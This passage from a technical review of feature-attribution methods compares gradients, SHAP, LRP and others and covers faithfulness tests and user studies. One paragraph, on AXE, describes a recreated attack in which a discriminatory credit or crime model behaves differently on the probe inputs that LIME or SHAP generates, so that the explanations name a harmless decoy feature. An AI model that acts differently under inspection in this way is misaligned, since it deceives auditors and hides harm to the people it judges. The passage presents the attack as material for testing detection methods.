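The gradient-based scores predict both small changes correctly. Occlusion predicts both single removals correctly, but it predicts a negative amount of bread when both ingredients are removed. The Shapley values are exact only for the last row, but their total squared error over the three removals is 0.5, compared with 1 for each of the other methods. KernelSHAP is designed to produce this result, since it requires the prediction to be exact with all features and with none, then minimizes the remaining errors.

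Han and colleagues prove that an explanation accurate for one set of altered inputs will be inaccurate for some other set, unless the model is as simple as the functions used to explain it. They call this a "no free lunch theorem", after similar results about learning algorithms.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) draws the harsher conclusion that a single explanation of a complex model gives the user no information unless the user also knows something about how simple the model is or how stable the explanation is. The baker could get the same scores, (0, 1), from a model that ignores flour. With clean data, the experimenter knows the target function and can therefore say that the scores hold as long as there is at least as much flour as yeast.

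Han and colleagues also propose a rule for choosing between methods. If the model is linear, the explanation should recover it. For continuous data, they therefore recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME, which return a linear model's weights. The other methods return the weights multiplied by the inputs. This rule assumes an answer to step 1. In the investment example, the weights show where to put the next dollar but not where the existing capital came from. Han and colleagues note that small changes to the other methods would make them return weights too, which supports the view that the methods differ in the question they answer.

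Their recommendation for binary data is more convincing. They favour LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion because slopes depend on input values between 0 and 1, which never occur in such data. The two formulas for XOR given earlier show why this is a problem.

The experiments in the paper fit the theory. Han and colleagues compared the methods on 100 inputs to a network that predicts life expectancy from a country's statistics. The gradient and SmoothGrad gave similar scores, and the five methods that scale or remove features formed a second cluster. The researchers then altered the features that each method ranked lowest, expecting the prediction to change little. The second cluster did best when they set these features to zero, while the gradient and SmoothGrad did best when they added noise instead.

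The account has limits. It does not cover guided backpropagation, Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT, whose scores depend on more than the model's outputs and slopes.

### Step 4: the network's wiring

For inputs that are never negative, these two networks both calculate min(x₁, x₂):

f = ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

g = ReLU(x₁) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

At (2, 1), f is 1 − 0 and g is 2 − 1. Alpha-beta LRP with α = 1 and β = 0 passes relevance only through positive inputs. All the relevance goes through ReLU(x₂) in f, giving scores of (0, 1), and through ReLU(x₁) in g, giving (1, 0). LRP therefore attributes the same prediction entirely to the yeast in f and entirely to the flour in g, even though both networks compute the same function. Guided backpropagation also gives (0, 1) for f and (1, 0) for g.

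The disagreement in g comes from the neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂), through which x₂ affects the output. This neuron enters the output with a minus sign, so the rule sends it no relevance. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) describes a related bias within single neurons. When a neuron has both positive and negative inputs, the α part of the rule assigns their joint effects to the positive inputs alone.

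Switching to the basic LRP rule removes the difference. In g, ReLU(x₁) has a relevance of 2 and passes all of it to x₁. The neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂) has a relevance of −1 and an input of 2 − 1 = 1, so it passes −2 to x₁ and 1 to x₂. The totals are (0, 1), the same as for f. They must match because the basic rule is equivalent to gradient times input on these networks, and the gradient depends only on the function.

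DeepLIFT's RevealCancel rule, introduced in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), also gives the same result for both networks, (0.5, 0.5), which matches the Shapley values. The rule treats a neuron's positive and negative inputs as two groups and averages each group's effect over the two orders in which they can be added.

Alpha-beta LRP lacks a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call implementation invariance, which requires that networks with identical outputs for every input get identical explanations. They point out that training can end at either of two equivalent networks depending on its random starting point. Since f and g are mirror images, the data would not favour either one. Repeating the interventions on networks trained from several seeds, as described earlier, is therefore a good test for this cause.

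The two LRP maps are defensible as descriptions of how each network reaches its answer, since the networks compute it differently. The scores (1, 0) are also a possible division of the credit, the one that results from adding the yeast first and the flour second. But the signs of some internal weights fixed that order, so a user who wants to know what the features contributed to the output has no reason to accept it.

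### Step 5: noise and smoothing

Sampling noise and smoothing look alike on a heatmap but need different remedies. At (2, 1), the gradient of min(x₁, x₂) is (0, 1). SmoothGrad with a noise level of σ = 0.5 has an exact average of about (0.08, 0.92), because the noise makes x₁ the smaller number 8% of the time. Smoothing causes this gap of 0.08, so more samples won't remove it. With 50 samples, each score also varies by about 0.04 from run to run, which is sampling noise. Using 5,000 samples cuts that variation to about 0.004. Lowering σ to 0.1 removes the gap, since x₁ is then practically never the smaller number.

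Han and colleagues prove that SmoothGrad approaches the gradient as the noise shrinks. They also show that integrated gradients approaches gradient times input as the averaged part of the path shrinks towards the input. In the jug example, averaging the slope over the whole path gives each person 0.5, averaging over the last three quarters gives 0.33, and averaging over the last half gives 0. If changing a setting makes two methods converge in this way, that setting is the cause of their disagreement. Whether to smooth at all then depends on whether the user cares about the model's behaviour at exactly this input or in the area around it.

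An experimenter could apply the five steps to the near-zero rank correlation that Krishna and colleagues found between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad on the pixels of photographs. The experimenter would first multiply SmoothGrad's scores by each pixel's difference from the baseline used for integrated gradients. If the correlation rises sharply, most of the disagreement arose because the two methods measure different quantities. If it stays near zero, the experimenter would next add up the signed scores within segments of the image. Neither method depends on the network's wiring, so the experimenter can skip step 4, then raise the number of samples and lower σ. Any remaining gap suggests saturation, interactions between distant parts of the photograph or a software error.

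## Testing which explanation is faithful to the model

If two methods estimate the same quantity, using the same baseline and the same rule for dividing joint effects, and still disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which, and both could be wrong. Both could also be wrong if they agreed, so the experimenter has to test each explanation against the model.

Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model is easy on a small clean dataset. The experimenter can run the model on every combination of features, calculate the exact value of the quantity the explanation is meant to measure, and compare each method's result with it. Photographs have far too many combinations for this, so researchers use indirect tests. They alter the input, the training data or the network and check whether the explanation fits the result. These tests don't require a known answer,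 but each can fail a correct explanation or pass a wrong one.

### Deleting features in order of score

If a method has found the features that matter, deleting the highest-scoring ones first should lower the output quickly. This is the idea behind pixel-flipping. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the usual formula for an input x and L deletions:

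deletion score = (1 / (L + 1)) × Σ [f(x) − f(x after k deletions)], for k = 1 to L

They then average this over all the images. The four-feature model used earlier, f = 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄, shows which explanations score well. Every feature is 1, so the output is 4, and deleting a feature means setting it to 0.

| Scores | Order of deletion | Output after each deletion | Deletion score |
|---|---|---|---|
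| Known answer (4, −3, 2, 1) | x₁, x₃, x₄, x₂ | 0, −2, −3, 0 | 4.2 |
| Method A (3, −4, 1, 2) | x₁, x₄, x₃, x₂ | 0, −1, −3, 0 | 4.0 |
| Method B (4, 3, 2, 1) | x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄ | 0, 3, 1, 0 | 2.4 |

The test detects B's missing minus sign, because deleting features in B's order removes the evidence against the result too early and the output goes back up. But the test uses only the order of the scores, so a method that returned (100, −1, 3, 2) would do as well as the known answer.

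Interactions between features cause a worse problem, because a deletion test can give the same score to explanations that credit opposite features. For the baker's function min(x₁, x₂) at (2, 1), setting either ingredient to zero takes the output from 1 to 0, and deleting the other then changes nothing. The explanations (1, 0) and (0, 1) therefore both get a deletion score of 0.67. Changing the inputs slightly does separate them, but that tests the function's sensitivity. If the baker wants to know what removing each ingredient would do, both explanations are wrong, because each gives zero to an ingredient whose removal takes the output to 0.

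A unanimous majority vote is just as uninformative. The winner keeps its majority after the first deletion and loses it after the second, whichever votes are deleted first, so scores of (0.9, 0.1, 0) do as well as three equal scores.

A related measure, which Tomsett and colleagues call faithfulness, is the correlation between an explanation's scores and the drops in the model's output when pixels are deleted one at a time. Occlusion uses these drops as its scores, so it gets a perfect result whenever it replaces pixels with the same value as the test. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) extends this point to LIME, the gradient and SHAP, each of which does best on such a test for some choice of altered inputs.

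### Retraining after deletion

A photograph with most of its pixels missing is unlike anything the network saw in training. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, and the accuracy of a ResNet-50 network fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information was therefore still there, and the original network had failed largely because the altered photographs were unfamiliar.

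Their test, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), builds this correction in. The experimenter deletes the highest-scoring pixels from every training and test image, trains new networks from scratch and sees how far accuracy falls. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for each method and each level of deletion. These are the ImageNet results with 90% of pixels removed, where a lower accuracy means that the method found more of the information:

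| How the pixels were chosen | Accuracy after retraining |
|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 70.4% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.2% |
| Gradient | 66.8% |
| Edge detector | 65.9% |
| At random | 63.5% |
| SmoothGrad, squaring each gradient before averaging | 11.1% |
| VarGrad, the variance of the noisy gradients | 10.4% |

Three popular methods did worse than random choice, partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels from most positive to most negative, so a pixel with a large negative slope counted as unimportant. Squaring the scores before ranking, with no averaging, made all three slightly better than random. Squaring alone doesn't explain the very large gains from the last two methods, which Hooker and colleagues leave as an open question. They noticed that these two tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels.

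A retrained network can easily fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR has a persistent bias towards blurry maps. An experiment in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also suggests this bias. Smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result up to that of Grad-CAM, whose maps are already smooth. In the same experiment, accuracy didn't drop for integrated gradients or guided backpropagation until 70% of the pixels were removed.

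Hooker and colleagues argue for retraining with a small synthetic dataset, which deserves a closer look. It has 16 features, and only four carry any signal z about the label:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

Here a is zero except in its first four entries, d has 16 entries, η is a disturbance shared by all the features, and ε is independent noise. Hooker and colleagues deleted features in the worst possible order, starting with the twelve uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if these features had been important. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all twelve were gone. They treat the quick fall without retraining as an error.

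The twelve features are suppressors. They record the disturbance η, and the best linear model generally gives them weight to cancel it. Deleting them damaged the original model because it relied on them. The retrained model could do without them because the four remaining features are enough to cancel the disturbance among themselves. Deletion without retraining tests what this model uses, while ROAR tests where the data hold information that some model could use. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network isn't the one that the method explained. They also note that accuracy may not fall until the last of a set of redundant features is removed.

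ROAR can even penalise a perfect explanation. In an example with three voters, each vote is scored by its exact contribution to the vote total against a baseline of zero, so a yes scores 1 and a no scores 0. ROAR replaces the highest-scoring vote in every ballot with the average, 0.5, and trains a new network to predict the majority. The missing vote was a yes unless all three voted no, so the majority voted yes exactly when at least one yes remains, and the new network can be right every time. Deleting a random vote from each ballot instead would cut its accuracy to 75%. Because ROAR favours scores whose deletions reduce accuracy more, it ranks the exact contributions below random scores.

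If the baseline is 0.5 and the scores explain the winning side's lead, the missing vote always belongs to the winner. Accuracy falls to 62.5%, which looks like a success. But both sets of scores are exact, and the results differ because of what the missing vote reveals. The same could happen with photographs, where the outline of a deleted region may reveal the object that was there.

### Rankings that depend on the test

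Tomsett and colleagues checked whether deletion tests agree with one another. They explained a CIFAR-10 image classifier with the gradient's magnitude, gradient times input, deep Taylor decomposition and a version of SHAP, and added an edge detector as a control. Gradient times input came first when they replaced deleted pixels with the dataset's average colour, but SHAP came first when they used random colours.

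They also ran the test backwards, deleting the lowest-scoring pixels first. With a good method, the output should then fall slowly. The ranking reversed, with the edge detector and deep Taylor decomposition doing best and gradient times input coming last.

Tomsett and colleagues offer two reasons. First, an edge detector gives low scores to large areas of flat colour, and painting over these removes little. Second, signed methods give negative scores, their lowest, to evidence against the result. Deleting that evidence should raise the output, but the network was already over 99% confident on 59% of the images, so the output could hardly rise. On images with a confidence of 80% or less, the signed methods did better than random.

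Even a single test was inconsistent between images. Tomsett and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance),

which is 1 if every image gives the same ranking of methods and 0 if the rankings are random. People often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector, whose consistent position had made the rankings look steadier. An average over 10,000 images may therefore say little about which map to trust for the next image. Tomsett and colleagues studied one network and one dataset, and they present the results as proof that such tests can be unreliable, not that they always are.

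*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), a larger comparison, shows the same pattern. In one of its tables, expected gradients ranks anywhere from 1st to 12th, depending on the faithfulness measure. When a paper reports only one deletion score, readers can't tell whether another replacement colour would have changed which method ranked first.

### Randomising the model

An explanation of a model should change if the model changes. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared each new heatmap with the original. Second, they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised them with over 95% accuracy, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

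As noted earlier, the gradient and Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation failed. The voting network f = h₁ − h₂ shows how a method can miss a change in the weights. Changing the last weight so that f = h₁ − 5h₂ lowers the output for a unanimous yes from 1 to −3. Guided backpropagation returns (1, 1, 1) for both networks because it discards the negative slope arriving at h₂, whatever its size.

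The results for integrated gradients and gradient times input depended on whether the scores kept their signs. The bird in one photograph stayed visible in both methods' heatmaps after several blocks of layers had become random, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. The correlation of the signed scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Both methods multiply by the input, so the picture remains visible even when the gradients are noise. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people can't judge by eye whether a heatmap depends on the model.

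Yona and Greenfeld point out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so a trained network and a random one might both respond to it, and their similar heatmaps could both be correct. They designed tasks in which the correct heatmaps had to differ. In one, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digit images and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. In the other, they paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object in both tasks, and its maps differed from those of a random network. The evidence consists mainly of example heatmaps, but a few clear cases are enough to show that the method's maps can depend on the model.

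Clean data can make this problem extreme. When three voters all vote yes, each vote has a Shapley value of 1/3 whether the model requires a majority or only one yes. The two models differ, but their explanations are identical and both correct. A randomisation test on such data needs inputs for which the two models should have different explanations.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found two further faults. The usual similarity measure is close to zero when two maps are uncorrelated, so a method that returned fresh random numbers each time would get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks also resemble noise, which gives them an advantage in these checks unrelated to faithfulness.

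The other fault is that randomising the top layers leaves much of the model intact. If the lower layers don't respond to a pixel, no weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave that pixel blank before and after randomisation. Strongly active neurons also tend to stay influential. Binder and colleagues proved that, under random weights, a group of neurons has at most about a 6% chance of contributing more to a neuron above than a group of the same size that is at least five times as active. In networks such as ResNet, skip connections carry signals around the randomised layer, and Binder and colleagues found that the class scores before and after randomisation were still clearly correlated.

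They also ran a deletion test on three networks, replacing the 30 highest-scoring patches of each photograph with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients, which is roughly the reverse of the randomisation ranking. Binder and several of his co-authors helped to invent LRP, and the deletion test has the weaknesses described above, so this result doesn't settle which methods are better. Still, they are right to recommend using randomisation only as a yes-or-no check of whether a method responds to the model at all, and not to rank the methods that pass.

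### Why some methods lose the later layers

Guided backpropagation is one of several methods that replace the gradient with a modified backward pass. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested many of these methods and found that nearly all ignore the later layers of a deep network. They also proved why this happens for alpha-beta LRP with α = 1 and β = 0.

This rule divides each neuron's relevance into shares that are never negative. For example, in a network with two neurons per layer, each neuron might pass 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly below and 40% to the other one. For class 1, the relevance starts at (1, 0) and becomes (0.6, 0.4) after one layer, (0.52, 0.48) after two and (0.504, 0.496) after three. For class 2, it starts at (0, 1) and becomes (0.496, 0.504) after three layers, so the two classes end up with almost the same map.

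Repeatedly mixing positive shares averages away any difference between the starting vectors. A long product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1, which sends every starting vector in the same direction, so the last layers can change only the overall size or sign of the map. Negative shares prevent this. If the second neuron's 40% share were negative, the same three layers would give (−0.07, 0.37) for class 1 and (−0.37, −0.07) for class 2, which are still at right angles.

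Sixt and colleagues tested this on 200 images for each of three networks. In one photograph of a cat and a dog, LRP with α = 1 gave nearly the same heatmap for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel". They also sent random relevance values back from the top of each network and measured how closely the results aligned. The results converged for LRP with α = 1 or α = 2, deep Taylor decomposition and PatternAttribution, but not for DeepLIFT or basic LRP. The problem also doesn't affect ordinary gradients or methods that use only the model's outputs. LRP with α = 1 converged almost completely even in a six-layer network.

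They confirmed that a bug in Adebayo and colleagues' code had kept guided backpropagation's maps identical when early layers were randomized. In their own corrected runs, the maps still did not change when the last layer changed.

This seems to contradict the benchmark of questions about coloured shapes, in which LRP with α = 1 was best at finding the right object. Two things probably reconcile the results. First, convolutional layers mix relevance mainly between nearby positions, so the upper layers can still move relevance from one region to another even if they can't change the detail within a region. Second, changing the question changes the network's activity, and the shares depend on that activity, whereas asking about a different class for the same photograph changes only where the relevance starts.

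Explaining two different classes for the same input is a quick extra check. If the maps match, the experimenter should delete the highlighted features and see whether both class scores change in the same way. In a network with only two classes they may well do so, in which case the matching maps are correct.

### What complete scores leave open

Passing all these tests would not make a score useful for every purpose. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who wants to know how the output would respond if one feature changed within some range around its present value. A rejected borrower, for example, might ask whether a higher income would help. The theorem has four premises:

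- The method satisfies completeness.
- It is linear, which here means that if the model is a sum of separate terms, each feature's score depends only on its own term.
- The baseline lies at least partly outside the range the user is asking about.
- The model could be any of a rich class of functions, including ones made of straight segments, as ReLU networks are.

No rule for reading the scores is guaranteed to beat guessing. When any rule uses a score to decide between two behaviours, such as rising and falling, its accuracies on the hardest rising model and the hardest falling model add up to at most 100%, which a coin flip also achieves.

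An example with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2. The function f(x) = x rises from 0 to 2. The function g rises from 0 to 3 at x = 1, then falls to 2 at x = 2. Completeness requires the feature's score to be 2 for both functions, even though f is rising near the input and g is falling. Linearity extends the argument to many features, because the other features' terms can't affect this score.

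Worst cases might never arise in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used each explanation method to judge whether raising a feature would increase the output and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature, when it changed by up to 10% of its spread in either direction. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images, where each feature was a single pixel.

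Both functions gain 2 between the baseline and the input, so the theorem doesn't show that SHAP or integrated gradients calculates contributions wrongly. The mistake is to use a contribution to answer a question about sensitivity. Anyone tracing a disagreement should already have caught this in the first step, but the mistake is common. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect.

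The gradient is still reliable for sufficiently small changes, and all the usual methods work on linear models. The proof assumes features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't cover yes-or-no votes. The user can also run the model on changed inputs, which can take a lot of computing for one question but gives an answer that needs no interpretation. If a ten-pixel watermark can shift the output by more than 1%, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect this more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. The calculation assumes that each pixel changes by up to 5% and that the output can't change faster than the input.

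### Testing without altered inputs

Rawal and colleagues want a test that uses neither a known answer nor unnatural inputs. Their method, AXE, takes the n features with the largest scores in an input's explanation and finds the k other examples in the dataset that are most similar in those features alone. If the model's predictions for these neighbours match its prediction for the input, the features in the explanation are predictive of the model's output. AXE repeats this for every input, using that input's own top n features, and reports how often the predictions match.

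The evidence for AXE comes from an attack designed to deceive explanation methods. Rawal and colleagues recreated this attack, in which a model makes decisions about credit or crime purely by sex or race but behaves differently on the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates, so that the explanation names a harmless feature instead. They then compared explanations that named the true feature with explanations that named the decoy. AXE scored the true explanations higher in all ten experiments, giving them at least 0.955 and the decoys at most 0.765. A test that adds noise to the top features failed in three of the ten, and one that adds noise to the bottom features failed in seven. These tests failed because, like LIME and SHAP, they rely on artificial inputs, on which the model behaves differently.

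The contest suited AXE because one feature determined every decision on real data. AXE does less well on clean datasets. In parity data, any incomplete set of features predicts nothing, so AXE gives every explanation the same score. In the suppressor example, AXE would favour x₁ over x₂ because x₁ alone predicts the output slightly better, although the model is equally sensitive to both.

Redundant features are the most serious difficulty. If x₁ and x₂ are always identical and the model uses only x₁, an explanation that credits x₂ still gets a perfect score. AXE uses only the model's predictions on the dataset, so it can't distinguish two models that agree on every example. This limits AXE's value in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), which applies it to groups of models that perform about equally well.

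Telling identical features apart takes an intervention, so anyone testing explanations on ordinary data must choose between unnatural inputs and blindness to redundancy.

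## Comparing explanations with what users expect

An explanation can pass every test of faithfulness and still mislead someone who misreads it. Heatmaps rarely come with instructions, so people rely on their own assumptions about what the colours mean. Four of these assumptions are easy to make, and no explanation method satisfies them all.

### Four expectations about a heatmap

| A reader may expect that | Methods that meet the expectation | Methods that do not |
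|---|---|---|
| Blank means unused | The signed gradient, on a linear model | Any method with a single baseline, if the feature equals its baseline; the gradient, where the output has levelled off |
| Brighter means more important | Integrated gradients and Shapley values, for credit; the gradient, for sensitivity | Guided backpropagation, for either |
| Missing evidence counts | The gradient; contribution methods whose baseline differs from "missing" | Gradient times input, if "missing" is coded as zero |
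| Changing a bright feature changes the output | Occlusion, for the replacement it made; the gradient, for very small changes | Integrated gradients, Shapley values, guided backpropagation |

When three voters all vote yes, no explanation method can meet both the first and last expectations. The voting network uses every vote, so a reader who thinks blank features are unused would be misled if any vote were blank. But switching any one vote leaves the winner unchanged, so a reader who expects highlighted features to change the output would be misled if any vote were highlighted. Shapley values meet the first expectation by giving each vote a score of 1/3, while occlusion meets the last by giving each a score of 0.

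A heatmap's brightness can also depend on how the data encode colour. In *Feature salience*, most methods gave a watermark's region higher scores when the watermark was present. After the experimenters inverted the colour coding, which changed the watermark's pixel values from high to low, the watermark lowered the scores instead. A region may therefore look bright on a heatmap partly because its pixels have high values.

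### The open top of a handwritten 4

A 4 with an open top differs from a 9 mainly by a missing stroke. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten 4 that the paper's network would classify as a 9 if someone added a horizontal line. A person asked why the digit is a 4 might well mention the gap.

Suppose a simple classifier compares the two digits using only the gap:

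f = 1 − 2g

Here g is 0 if the gap is blank and 1 if a stroke fills it. A positive output means 4 and a negative output means 9, so a blank gap gives 1 and a filled one gives −1. The gap decides everything, but its score for the 4 depends on the method:

| Method | Score for the blank gap |
|---|---|
| Gradient | −2 |
| Gradient times input, blank coded as 0 | 0 |
| Gradient times input, blank coded as −1 | 1 |
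| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, blank baseline | 0 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley values, baseline of 0.5 | 1 |
| Occlusion, filling the gap with a stroke | 2 |

If blank pixels are coded as zero, gradient times input multiplies their gradients by zero, so the one feature that matters disappears from the map. Integrated gradients with a blank baseline also returns nothing, correctly, because the model's output is the same for an empty image as for the 4, which leaves no difference in output to divide among the pixels.

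The gradient highlights the gap, but its sign is easy to misread. A score of −2 means adding ink would count against a 4. A reader who sees the gap coloured blue may conclude that the gap itself counts against a 4, when it actually counts in favour of one.

Dhurandhar and colleagues call the missing stroke a pertinent negative, a medical term for an absent symptom that supports a diagnosis. For example, a patient with a cough and fever but no chills probably has flu, not pneumonia. Their method searches for the smallest addition to the image that changes the classification, and penalizes additions that make the image unrealistic. This answers the question "why a 4 and not a 9?" *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) separates that question from the plain "why a 4?" and argues that most tests of explanations cover only the plain one.

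A missing feature may also have no fixed location. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to detect whether an image contains a green pixel. For the "no green pixel" output, integrated gradients highlighted the pixels of other colours and did not show that green mattered. Hesse and colleagues then explained the same output for an image that contained a green pixel, and that pixel received a negative score. They recommend using both kinds of map.

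Overlooking the effect of a feature's absence can leave a fault in a network uncorrected. In a dataset of skin photographs, Hesse and colleagues added a colourful patch to every benign training example. Penalising attributions to the patch in the "benign" output stopped the network from relying heavily on it as a sign of benign skin. But the network still used the patch's absence as a sign of cancer, and it recognised only 17% of malignant examples that had a patch. Also penalising attributions to the patch in the "malignant" output raised this to 43%.

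### How people read the scores

Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, propose that people interpret a heatmap by comparing it with the one they would have drawn. Before seeing the map, they expect the AI to classify the image as they would. They then update that expectation. For an image x, a heatmap e and a possible answer c,

P(c | e, x) is proportional to P(c | x) × exp(−λ(1 − s)),

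where s is the cosine similarity between the heatmap and the person's own map for that answer, and λ sets how strongly a mismatch counts. Suppose someone thinks the AI will answer "toaster" with a probability of 70% and "quill" with 30%. The heatmap has a similarity of 0.5 to their toaster map and 0.9 to their quill map. If λ is 5, the odds of "quill" rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and its probability becomes 76%.

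The test of the theory used 89 photographs, 59 of which the network had misclassified. Forty-one people guessed the network's answer from the photograph alone, and another 46 also saw a heatmap. Without heatmaps, people expected the network to give the correct label 73% of the time. Heatmaps helped people anticipate the network's mistakes but made them slightly worse at predicting its correct answers, and on 33 of the photographs the heatmap made their guesses less accurate overall. The theory's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.86 with people's responses.

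Part of that correlation comes from what people expected before they saw a heatmap, although including the heatmap improved the predictions. The maps that people "would have drawn" also came from separate groups. For the correct label, participants were asked only to enclose the object, and Yang and colleagues excluded 95 of 160 participants because their drawings differed too much from the consensus. The study therefore supports the narrower claim that people compare heatmaps with a shared idea of where the object is. If a network relies on the background, people will think a faithful heatmap is wrong.

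People also misjudge scores that are printed on the words of a sentence. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) showed each of 50 crowdworkers 150 review sentences with every word shaded at random. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7. Because the shading was random, accurate ratings would have depended on it alone. But across the 7,500 ratings, participants judged short words to be less important than their shading indicated, and words in short sentences to be more important. The strength of a word's sentiment also affected the ratings. Words with equal scores can therefore seem unequally important, which matters for clean data in which every word counts the same. Replacing the shading with bar charts removed the effect of word length.

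In interviews reported in *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026), four of nine people without training in machine learning treated SHAP scores as a guide to what to change. The scores were for an application to raise a credit card limit. All nine correctly read which features had contributed most and whether each had helped or hurt. One of the four, for example, mistook contribution for sensitivity, reasoning that because three features had contributed negatively, their values must be too low and should go up.

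*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi and colleagues, 2021) tested how well people could act on explanations. Participants edited hotel reviews to make a classifier less confident that a review was genuine or fake. When the classifier was a simple linear model, seeing its coefficients during their own training helped them. When it was BERT, a transformer, popular explanations of single predictions were no better than no explanation, but a list of word weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT did help. One likely reason is that these weights apply to every review, while the scores explaining one prediction may not apply to the next.

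### Choosing between explanations that disagree

In the interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, 21 of the 25 data scientists called the set of top features the most critical information in an explanation. They typically looked at the top five to ten. Nineteen of them counted differences in sign as disagreement, and 18 counted differences in the order of the top features.

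A separate study asked 25 people, 13 from universities and 12 from industry, to choose between explanations. Each saw five pairs of bar charts explaining a neural network's predictions about criminal defendants, with scores for all seven features. In 68% of responses, participants said the two explanations mostly or completely disagreed. When they saw any disagreement, they could choose either explanation or answer "it depends". They chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was an option, and gradient times input in 7.0%.

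Participants' reasons for choosing an explanation had little to do with whether it was faithful to this network. About a third cited a method's theory or how recently it was published, and 23% said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data. Another 32% chose the explanation that better matched their intuition. One participant rejected an explanation because it "seems unlikely that all features contributed to a positive classification".

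On clean data, that objection could lead someone to reject the correct answer. In the unanimous vote, if the stated quantity is the Shapley value against three no votes, the scores (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) are exactly right and (1, 0, 0) is wrong. A user who knows what the scores measure and still prefers (1, 0, 0) must be judging by plausibility, or perhaps convenience, rather than faithfulness. This is an inference from how the data are built and still needs a user study, which would have to state the baseline because a sparse map can be correct for a different one.

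Wanting fewer highlighted features can be reasonable. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment with 100 participants in which larger explanations slowed responses and lowered satisfaction. But researchers can also encourage this preference by how they word their question. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people chose the best of four heatmaps after reading that the highlighted regions should not be so broad as to be uninformative. The study matched the size of the highlighted areas, so the instruction probably did little harm there. On data where every feature is relevant, it would steer people away from the correct heatmap, which covers the whole input.

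### Do more faithful explanations help?

User satisfaction would be a convenient measure if it rose and fell with understanding. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this link with 200 participants, using data for which the correct explanation was known. Participants saw jagged curves in which a planted peak meant class A and a planted valley meant class B. Random peaks and valleys of similar size hid the planted one, and a heatmap indicated where to look. The experimenters shifted the heatmap to overlap the planted feature by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the simulated AI's answer for 20 new curves.

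| Overlap with the planted feature | Correct predictions (chance is 50%) | Participants who could name the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Faithfulness clearly helped, but the study could not establish whether the drop from 100% to 85% was real, and many people stayed near chance even with perfect heatmaps. Participants' ratings of the explanations correlated with their accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct, so satisfaction did not show who had understood flawed heatmaps, where a warning would be most useful. The experiment used no real model and only 15% of each curve was relevant, so the exact percentages may not carry over to clean data.

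A pilot study with 33 people in *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) had a similar result. The paper's explanations predicted the effect of removing part of an image far better than competing ones, and they also most often helped participants predict the model's decisions. The paper reports that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, 2026) added text written by language models to explanation charts and surveyed 128 people. On five-point scales, perceived understanding rose by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26. The survey did not test understanding. Its results show that people felt better informed, which is different from what Baer and colleagues measured.

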